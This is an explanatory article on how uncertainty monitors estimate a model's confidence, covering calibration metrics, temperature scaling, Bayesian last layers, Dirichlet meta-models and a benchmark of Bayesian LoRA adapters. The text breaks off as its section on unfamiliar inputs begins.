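# How monitors estimate an AI model's uncertainty with Bayesian heads, ensembles and conformal prediction

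## What is an uncertainty monitor, and how is its quality measured?

An uncertainty monitor is a component that estimates how likely a machine-learning model's output is to be wrong. The monitored model, called the primary model, does the task itself, such as labelling an X-ray, finding pedestrians in a camera frame or answering a question in text. The monitor gives each output a number, usually between 0 and 1, which practitioners call a confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of why this number matters. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and an automated diagnosis system should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor.

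Engineers build uncertainty monitors in several ways. A Bayesian head puts a probability distribution over the weights of a network's last layer. A deep ensemble compares the predictions of several networks trained for the same task. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that gets larger as uncertainty increases.

### Object level and meta-level

Psychologists have long separated a task from its assessment. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides human cognition into an object level, where learning and remembering take place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, which updates the meta-level's model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level.

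Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memory as readings from an imperfect instrument, and one experiment they recount shows why. College students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a coming test, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Motivation may have played some part, but the result fits the explanation that students used a sensible rule for when to stop studying but monitored their memory inaccurately.

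Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, carries the scheme over to AI. The primary model works at the object level and the monitor at the meta-level. What the monitor produces is a cue, a term that psychologists use for quick signals about the quality of one's own thinking, such as the feeling that an answer is right. In an AI system a cue is typically a cheap detector that can set off a more expensive process. Shakarian describes four kinds of error detector:

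- an auxiliary model that predicts when the primary model will fail;
- alternative models for the same task, whose differing answers serve as evidence of an error;
- critique models, which return comments in ordinary language as well as a verdict;
- consistency checks, which test an output against rules or requirements.

He also counts uncertainty estimation as a cue, similar to the auxiliary error predictor. Control is whatever the system does next, such as calling a stronger model or a person.

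Cues can mislead both people and machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry gives the example of fluency, the ease with which information comes to mind. Fluency often accompanies correct recall, but in hurried reasoning it creates an illusion of correctness. Similarly, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an AI model that flags errors also makes errors of its own.

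None of these terms implies that a model is conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition in AI as a functional capacity and explicitly excludes conscious introspection. It also counts monitoring as metacognitive only if the result is available for later evaluation or control. Nelson and Narens had earlier described a mechanism that fails this condition, a "spylike" one that has information about a system but no power over it. A monitor whose confidence scores go into a log file nobody opens is an example. Its accuracy can still be measured, so a monitor's quality is a separate subject from the use of its warnings.

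### What a monitor can observe

A monitor's position limits the evidence it can use. Some monitors are part of the primary model, such as a final layer that produces a spread of predictions alongside the prediction itself and is trained with the rest of the network. Such a monitor can use the weights, the intermediate activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and, during training, the data. However, changing the monitor means retraining part of the model. The answer and the uncertainty estimate also depend on the same learned features, so a defect in those features can damage both. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defect, called feature collapse. An unconstrained network can map inputs unrelated to its training examples to the same features as those examples, and no output layer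 can then identify the inputs as new.

Other monitors attach to a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. A small add-on reads the model's hidden activations or raw output scores and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with mistakes. If the add-on only reads these values, the model's answers don't change, which is convenient when the model has been tested. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, and the add-on cannot recover information that the frozen features have discarded.

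Some monitors have access only to a model's outputs, which is the usual situation for a customer of a commercial language model. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) surveys the methods available to such a monitor. It can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how consistent the answers are. If the provider also returns probabilities for tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates, the monitor can read the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. For open questions, a variant called p(true) first gets an answer, then asks separately whether that answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token probabilities separate right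 answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so a monitor is at a disadvantage without them. However, an output-only monitor can be a different model, which may not share the primary model's blind spots.

What a confidence estimate refers to also depends on when it is made. Nelson and Narens distinguished prospective judgements, about a response still to come, from retrospective ones, about a response already given. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that reason at length before they answer. Confidence before the reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question at all, while confidence afterwards is about whether this particular answer is right. The paper's training method therefore uses a separate target for each, the first for a group of attempts and the second for the individual attempt. A monitor's number is hard to interpret unless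 its builder says which of these events it refers to.

### Calibration, discrimination and four scores

A monitor's quality depends on both calibration and discrimination. A monitor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues write this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists measure similar properties in people, which they call bias and sensitivity, and Chuprov and colleagues warn against conflating sources of error. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, was overconfident on a set of multiple-choice questions, but gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one about 78% of the time.

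For example, suppose a primary model gives 100 answers. The monitor assigns confidence 0.9 to 50 of them, 40 of which are right, and confidence 0.6 to the other 50, 30 of which are right. Overall accuracy is 70%.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the most common measure of calibration. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

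ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. The upper group in the example has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The lower group has no gap, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Because ECE is an average, overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The result also depends on where the bin edges fall. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal bins and acknowledged that the binning might have affected one of their results. They also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for applications where the worst case matters. In the example it is 0.1. ECE's most serious omission is that it does not measure discrimination. A monitor that assigns 0.7 to all 100 answers in the example has an ECE of exactly 0, although its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

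The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the monitor's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the upper group, each of the 40 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 10 wrong ones adds 0.81, for a total of 8.5. The lower group adds 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12. The monitor's score is the combined total of 20.5 divided by 100 answers, or 0.205. The constant monitor scores slightly worse, at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

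The two scores are close because most of each comes from the primary model's accuracy. When that accuracy is 70%, a perfectly calibrated monitor with no discrimination always scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Separating the two groups lowers the first monitor's score by 0.01, and overconfidence raises it by 0.005, giving 0.205. This dependence on accuracy makes Brier scores hard to compare across primary models. If a model is right 95% of the time, a monitor that assigns 0.95 to every answer gets a much better score, 0.0475, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

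**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards both calibration and discrimination, and only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. However, NLL penalises extreme confidence in wrong answers much more heavily. If the monitor gives a wrong answer confidence 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and raising the confidence to 0.9999 barely increases it because the maximum is 1. The same change doubles the NLL penalty from 4.6 to 9.2, and at confidence 1 the penalty is infinite. NLL therefore suits settings where confident errors are disastrous, but these heavy penalties also mean that a handful of mislabelled test questions can dominate the total. It is also impossible to tell from the total whether poor calibration or poor discrimination is to blame.

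**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, so halving every confidence doesn't change it, even if the halved values are far too low. It also averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no one would use.

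The table sets the two monitors beside a third one, made by relabelling the first monitor's 0.9 as 0.8.

| Monitor | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the answers, 0.6 for the rest | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for half the answers, 0.6 for the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |

Relabelling fixes a monitor's calibration but doesn't change its discrimination, and roughly the same is true of any correction applied after the fact. A small adjustment is therefore enough for a monitor that ranks cases well but reports inaccurate probabilities. If a monitor is well calibrated but can't rank cases, improving it requires better evidence.

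Some language models behave almost like the constant monitor. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many of the language models it tested on multiple-choice questions put nearly all their probability on one option. Their confidence was almost the same for every question, so it gave no useful information about any particular answer.

### Why a softmax probability is not yet a confidence

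A network that chooses among classes already produces numbers that look like confidences, and the monitor that needs the least computation reports the largest one. The network's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These numbers are always positive and add up to one, but the network isn't necessarily right in 87% of the cases where it gives 0.867.

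Training does not supply that guarantee, even though it usually minimises NLL, which favours true probabilities. Guo and colleagues showed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by raising its confidence, and this extra confidence is unjustified on new data. They followed a 110-layer image network during training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. While its NLL on test data was getting worse, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was learning to classify better as its probabilities became less accurate.

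Networks of that type had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, against 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, or with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim these features caused the miscalibration.

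Their remedy, temperature scaling, takes a few steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and set aside labelled examples that it has not trained on.
2. Run the network on these examples and store the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, apply the softmax and compute the NLL of the true labels. Search for the T that makes this NLL smallest.
4. From then on, divide the logits of every new input by that same T before the softmax.

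A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The search for T has only one unknown and takes a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, yet it cut ECE on the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a whole table of numbers, raised ECE to 25.5% because its many parameters overfitted the small held-out set. Temperature scaling failed to help only on a collection of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 1%.

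Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, so it lowers the network's confidence everywhere without identifying which predictions are more doubtful. With two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, though the ranking may shift somewhat with more classes. The method also assumes that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive later.

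These measurements describe the image and text classifiers of 2017, and their details may not apply to newer designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studied later model families. It compared models both before and after temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide calibration trends between models.

A language model's calibration depends heavily on how it was trained, and size alone is a poor guide to it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered immediately, even at a billion parameters or fewer. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, could also break the calibration. *Semantic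 Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, worsened ECE in most model families, with Mistral's models as an exception. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models directly for their confidence and also found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models. Only a check against labelled answers can establish whether a given model is well calibrated on a given task.

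### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model's confidence can be low for different reasons. A network trained on European birds may be uncertain about a photograph of a toucan because it had no toucans in its training data. A few hundred labelled examples would fix that. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. A network may also be uncertain about a handwritten digit so sloppy that people split evenly between 1 and 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when a model has learned everything it can from the data.

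A monitor's warnings would be more useful if it reported epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, since epistemic uncertainty calls for more data and aleatoric uncertainty calls for a clearer input or a person's judgement. A standard method averages the predictions of several plausible models and takes the entropy of that average as the total uncertainty. Entropy measures spread, and is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The average entropy of the models' individual predictions counts as aleatoric. The rest of the total, which measures how far the models disagree, counts as epistemic. If two models both predict 50%, there is 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. If one predicts 0% and the other 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

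Researchers dispute the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the definitions themselves conflict. Their example is the second case above, in which a learner has narrowed everything down to two models, one predicting 0% and the other 100%. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by the models' disagreement, but close to zero if measured by the number of models still possible, which is also a respectable definition. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error, however much data is collected. Some researchers count that error as aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others object that a better class of model could.

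Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison led by Bálint Mucsányi in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so they ranked inputs in much the same order. They conclude that no exact split is possible. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) find that when a model is systematically off, common methods overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that in large networks the epistemic estimate can shrink towards zero, so the total mostly follows the aleatoric part.

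However, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each kind of uncertainty its own parameters and its own training target, prediction error for one and persistent disagreement over labels for the other. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates on five benchmarks while preserving predictive performance.

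Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, questioned whether a good method's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be uncorrelated. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the target values from functions and noise they chose, so that they could calculate the true uncertainties and test 17 methods against them. The true uncertainties were also correlated, at 0.42 on average when epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of functions that still fit the data, so accurate estimates should be somewhat correlated too. Estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value, while those from one method based on decision trees reached 1.00. Under this definition, the estimates were less entangled than earlier work had suggested.

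However, Wizgall and colleagues prefer a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes the primary model's systematic error, and every method tracked that quantity less well than it tracked the spread. This agrees with Jiménez and colleagues' criticism. The experiments also cover only regression, the prediction of continuous quantities, so they don't establish how far the milder conclusion applies to classifiers.

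An exact division therefore seems impossible, and whether a division is even partly useful depends on the method and on which definition its builder had in mind. Kirchhof and colleagues want to keep the two terms but ask researchers to state what each estimate is for. They point to a design based on the task, in which one estimator checks whether an input lies too far from the training data, another measures the uncertainty of the softmax, and either can block the answer.

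## How does a Bayesian head estimate uncertainty?

A Bayesian head gives the weights of a network's last layer a probability distribution instead of single values, and measures how much the network's predictions vary across that distribution. This variation matters because training data rarely determine a single best set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted almost as well, but ordinary training keeps only one. When the alternatives give widely different predictions for a new input, the network's answer depends partly on which set training happened to keep.

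### Prior, posterior and prediction

The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weight values are plausible before any data arrive. Each training example then raises the probability of the weights that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. The distribution after all the examples is the posterior. For a new input, the head averages the predictions of all possible weights, and more probable weights count for more. This average is the predictive distribution:

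p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new input, y its unknown output, w the weights and D the training data.

This calculation is infeasible for a whole network. The output depends on the weights in a complicated way, so the integral has no formula. Even storing how the weights vary together takes one number for every pair of weights, which is a hundred trillion numbers for ten million weights.

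The last layer is much simpler. The rest of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ, and the last layer only multiplies these features by its weights and adds up the results. A last layer with 512 features and one output needs a 512 × 512 table, or about 262,000 numbers. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the features are fixed, the posterior is Gaussian too and has an exact formula. For regression, the variance of the prediction is then

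variance = φᵀSφ + σ²

where S is the covariance of the weights and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. The term φᵀSφ is the epistemic part, which shrinks as data accumulate, and σ² is the aleatoric part.

Suppose a network estimates house prices from photographs, in units of $100,000, using only two features. One responds to detached houses and the other to sea views, though learned features seldom have such clear meanings. The weight on each feature has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The training data are six detached houses without a sea view, each with features (1, 0).

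The posterior formula adds precisions, which are the inverses of variances. The first weight starts with a precision of 1, and each of the six houses adds 1/0.25 = 4, for a total of 25. The weight's variance therefore falls to 1/25 = 0.04. The houses carry no information about the second weight, so its variance stays at 1. This makes S equal to diag(0.04, 1), a table with these two variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

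Another detached house without a view has features (1, 0) and a predictive variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. A house with a spectacular view might have features (1, 2) and a variance of 1² × 0.04 + 2² × 1 + 0.25 = 4.29. The 95% range extends about $106,000 on either side of the estimate for the first house and $406,000 for the second. The head thus identifies the input that depends on an untested weight, which a single temperature applied to every input cannot do.

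### Feature collapse

Suppose the network also maps a photograph of a doll's house to (1, 0). The variance is again 0.29, because the head receives only the features, and these are identical to those of a familiar house.

This is the feature collapse that Wizgall and colleagues described, and ordinary training does little to prevent it. The training loss depends only on the training examples, so it favors features that help predict their prices and has no term that would move doll's houses away from real ones. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. After 100 ordinary houses, the first weight's precision is 401 and the variance at (1, 0) falls to 0.2525, for the doll's house as well as the ordinary ones.

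An unfamiliar input can even get a lower variance than the training examples. The variance depends on the size of the features, so a blurred picture that barely activates either feature, with values (0.1, 0), gets a variance of 0.2504 after training on the original six houses. A low variance from a Bayesian head therefore means that the training data narrowed down the weights this input uses, whether or not the input resembles that data.

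### Fitting the distribution after training or during it

The exact formula applies to regression with fixed features. Classification requires an approximation because the softmax between the weights and the probabilities rules out an exact answer. Training the features together with the head, which engineers often want to do, also requires an approximation.

The Laplace approximation comes after training. An engineer trains the network in the usual way and takes the finished last-layer weights as the centre of a Gaussian. The width comes from the curvature of the training loss, that is, how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. A sharp rise means that the data rule out other values, so the variance is small. If F is the table of curvatures and λ the precision of the prior, the covariance is

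S = (F + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In the house example, the curvature is 24 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With λ = 1, the variances are again 0.04 and 1. The agreement is exact because the loss in that example is a perfect parabola. A classifier's loss isn't, so the Gaussian matches the posterior only near the trained weights and can miss a lopsided valley, or another good solution further away.

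A variational method instead chooses a family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, do this during training. Their head has a Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance S, and for regression with T training examples they maximise

(1/T) Σ [ log N(yₜ | w̄ᵀφₜ, σ²) − φₜᵀSφₜ / (2σ²) ] − (1/T) KL(q ‖ p)

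The logarithm rewards accurate predictions from the average weights. The term after it penalises uncertainty in the weights that the training examples use. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the head's distribution q is from the prior p. It keeps the variances from shrinking to zero, but the factor 1/T reduces its influence as the data grow. For the six houses, these terms balance when the first weight has a variance of 0.04. The second weight's variance appears in no example's penalty, so it stays at the prior's value of 1.

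Harrison and colleagues train on a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the training data averaged over the weights. They avoid using the marginal likelihood itself because it can't be split into the small batches that large-scale training requires, and because flexible features can make the resulting posterior far too narrow. Joint training could in principle also make the posterior too narrow, but they report that the randomness of batch training prevented this in practice.

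For classification they use a looser bound, which they can compute without drawing random weights. This makes training steadier but adds some bias. At prediction time, the head averages probabilities rather than logits, so uncertainty about the weights lowers its confidence. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and one gives the favoured of two classes a lead of 0 logits while the other gives it a lead of 4. The average lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the separate leads correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74.

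An engineer can also apply the same objective to a trained network by freezing the features and fitting only the head and the noise variance, but any collapse in the features then remains. Another variant also puts a distribution over the weights that produce the features. Different plausible feature extractors might then map the doll's house to different places, revealing that it is unfamiliar, but fitting this distribution gives up much of the simplicity of a last-layer method.

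The computation for the basic head grows with the square of the number of features, and one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its uncertainty. Harrison and colleagues say this adds almost no computation to standard networks, and they report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines. The head is harder to scale to a language model, which has a separate set of last-layer weights for every token in its vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 150,000 tokens, a full covariance for each token would take about 2.5 trillion numbers.

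### A Dirichlet monitor on a frozen classifier

Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, attach a small monitor to a frozen image classifier. The monitor reads features from several of the classifier's layers and compresses each set with a separate small layer of its own. A final layer combines the results into one positive number α for each class.

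These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the total, α₀, and a larger total indicates less uncertainty about the predicted probabilities. With three classes, (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both predict 80%, 10% and 10%, but the second distribution is much more concentrated around those values, a difference that a single softmax output cannot represent.

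The monitor trains on the classifier's original training set. For an input with true class y, its objective is

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth curve close to the logarithm. The difference between the ψ terms is the expected log-probability of the right class. The KL term pulls the distribution towards one that treats every list of probabilities as equally likely, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Shen and colleagues also changed the rule for ending training. They added noise to some held-out images, treated these as unfamiliar, and stopped when the monitor was best at separating them from the clean ones.

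The method is Bayesian in form, but the monitor's own weights have single values, so it is not a Bayesian head in the sense of the house example. This affects what α₀ means. For an input whose label is never in doubt, the objective is highest when the right class has α = 1 + 1/λ and every other class has α = 1, whether the training data contain six similar examples or six thousand. A high α₀ therefore isn't a count of evidence, and experiments are needed to show whether it drops for unfamiliar inputs.

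In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the monitor's epistemic score usually detected pictures from outside the training dataset better than the classifier's own softmax entropy. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and mixed its test pictures with pictures from elsewhere. Softmax entropy separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.864, and the epistemic score raised this to 1.000. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.981. The gains varied more for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.943 on house numbers but only from 0.801 to 0.819 on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes.

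Finding mistakes on familiar pictures was harder. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's entropy had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.858 for the best of the monitor's scores. On CIFAR-10, both had an AUROC of 0.92, but the monitor did better on a measure that gives more weight to how many flagged cases are real errors. The comparison is not exact because Shen and colleagues tested the monitor on errors in its own predictions, which can differ from the classifier's.

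In one of their ablations, replacing the monitor with a linear one that read only the final layer lowered AUROC from 1.000 to 0.906 on house numbers and from 0.981 to 0.888 on Tiny ImageNet. This is consistent with feature collapse, in which the final features lose evidence of unfamiliarity that earlier layers contain. But the linear monitor was also a simpler model, so the missing layers may not account for the whole drop. The amount of training data mattered much less, as a full monitor trained on a random tenth of the examples still reached 0.999 and 0.972.

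### Bayesian adapters for language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by freezing its original weights and training adapters inside it, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where A and B are two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,500. This makes a distribution over the adapter's weights practical to compute, and unlike a distribution over the last layer, it covers changes deep inside the model.

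Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare four ways to fit such a distribution.

- Laplace-LoRA starts from a trained adapter and uses the curvature of the loss, as in the last-layer version. It then treats the model's logits as a linear function of small changes in the adapter, so their covariance is JSJᵀ. The matrix J, which records how much each logit responds to each adapter weight, plays the part that φ plays in a last layer.
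- BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, learns a mean and a variance for every weight in A during fine-tuning, while B keeps single values. Each training step draws one random version of A and improves a variational objective.
- ScalaBL puts the distribution over only r numbers per adapter, where r is the rank. These numbers sit between B and A and scale the directions in which the adapter can change the model. Samplawski and several co-authors developed this method themselves.
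- Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. A binary search finds the largest noise level that leaves the NLL on a reference dataset almost unchanged.

These distributions describe uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. They leave out uncertainty about the frozen weights, so if the model never learned a fact in pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, the possible adapters may all give the same wrong answer.

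### What Bayesian Adaptation Gym tested

Samplawski and colleagues released their benchmark in June 2026 to establish where Bayesian adapters are worth using. They tested text models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. They fitted rank-8 adapters to two projections in every attention layer and to the output layer, trained for 5,000 steps in most experiments, and averaged results over four random seeds. Besides the four Bayesian adapters, they tested ordinary fine-tuning with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten adapters, and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter at prediction time.

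Every task has a short list of possible answers, so the results don't cover free text. The older tasks are science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), academic questions (MMLU) and Winogrande, in which the model chooses which of two names fills a gap in a sentence. To these Samplawski and colleagues added:

- Circuit Logic, in which the model works out whether a logic circuit drawn in text characters outputs true or false;
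- SLAKE, with yes-or-no questions about radiology images;
- MathVerse and MMStar, whose questions require the model to understand a diagram or picture;
- SymbolicRegressionQA, a new task in which the model sees a plotted curve and picks its equation from four options.

The benchmark averages ten predictions for methods that need several. BLoB, for example, draws ten adapters, runs the whole model with each and averages the ten lists of probabilities. Ten is a small sample, so if the probability of an answer varies between adapters with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average still has a random error of about 0.06.

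Averaging also makes these methods slow. They all took much longer per prediction than ordinary fine-tuning, and none was much faster than the rest. Most needed no more peak memory than a single adapter, because the samples run one after another. The exception was Laplace-LoRA, whose memory needs rose steeply with model size. It doesn't run the whole model ten times, but it was still slower than ordinary fine-tuning. A typical training run took 5 to 20 minutes, but an ensemble multiplies training and storage by ten. A Bayesian last layer would avoid repeated runs of the full model. The benchmark's software supports one, but the published experiments do not include it.

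### Why temperature scaling did so well

On the older tests, a single temperature often worked about as well as a distribution over thousands of weights. The table gives ECE for the 8-billion-parameter text model. The MMLU column is for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, and the Winogrande columns are for the smallest and largest training sets tested.

| Method | OpenBookQA | MMLU physics | Winogrande, 160 examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples |
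|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.056 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.132 | 0.058 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.177 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.223 | 0.126 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.219 | 0.152 | 0.023 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.238 | 0.231 | 0.041 |

On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling and BLoB had the same expected calibration error. Negative log-likelihood was 0.221 for temperature scaling and 0.217 for BLoB, compared with 0.350 for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 92% for every method.

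Samplawski and colleagues attribute this to a lack of headroom, meaning room for fine-tuning to improve the model. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. If the model already knows nearly everything the task requires, the adapter has little to learn, and uncertainty about its weights is a poor guide to which questions the model will get wrong. The remaining problem is general overconfidence, which a single temperature can fix. A test of this kind can make an elaborate method look good compared with uncorrected fine-tuning, even though adjusting the temperature would provide most of the same benefit with almost no extra work.

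Other tasks had more room for improvement, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6% on SymbolicRegressionQA and from 78.9% to 89.2% on SLAKE. On MathVerse, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.3% while NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76, because the model became more confident but barely more accurate.

However, the usefulness of Bayesian adapters seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on headroom. When trained on all 10,000 SymbolicRegressionQA examples, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for BLoB and 0.026 for ScalaBL. Winogrande's nested training sets allowed a direct test of the effect of data. With 160 examples, BLoB halved the ECE of ordinary fine-tuning and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.9%. With 10,234 examples, the methods' results were close. This fits the theory, because a posterior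 narrows as data accumulate, and the average prediction over it approaches the prediction of a single set of weights.

On Winogrande, temperature scaling had the advantage of 30,164 labelled examples set aside for fitting the temperature, even when the training set had only 160. A developer with so few labels would have to divide them between fitting the adapter and fitting the temperature. The temperature is a single number and needs far fewer than 30,000 examples, but the result doesn't show how well the method works when labels are scarce for both steps.

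A model could also have a low ECE without having learned the task. On Winogrande with 640 training examples, the smallest text model trained with BLoB had an ECE of 0.016 but an accuracy of 50.1%, no better than guessing between two names. Its NLL of 0.694 is almost exactly the score for answering "50%" every time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 57.4% accuracy, but with very poor calibration.

Laplace-LoRA could overcorrect the overconfidence of ordinary fine-tuning and leave a model underconfident. On ARC-Challenge, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 87.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.429. Overconfidence cannot produce so large an ECE at that accuracy, so the model must have been badly underconfident. TFB usually corrected too little, possibly because its reference dataset in this benchmark was the training set. An overfitted adapter has a very low NLL on its training data, so even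 slight noise may have changed the NLL by more than TFB permits.

Two further checks suggest that the main pattern isn't specific to one set-up. Changing the adapter's rank made little difference, and a model from Google's Gemma 3 family gave similar results. With 640 Winogrande examples, BLoB cut Gemma's ECE from 0.311 to 0.110.

### Results on unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian methods ought to help most when inputs change, since their predictions should spread out more where the data are less informative. Samplawski and colleagues tested this in three ways.

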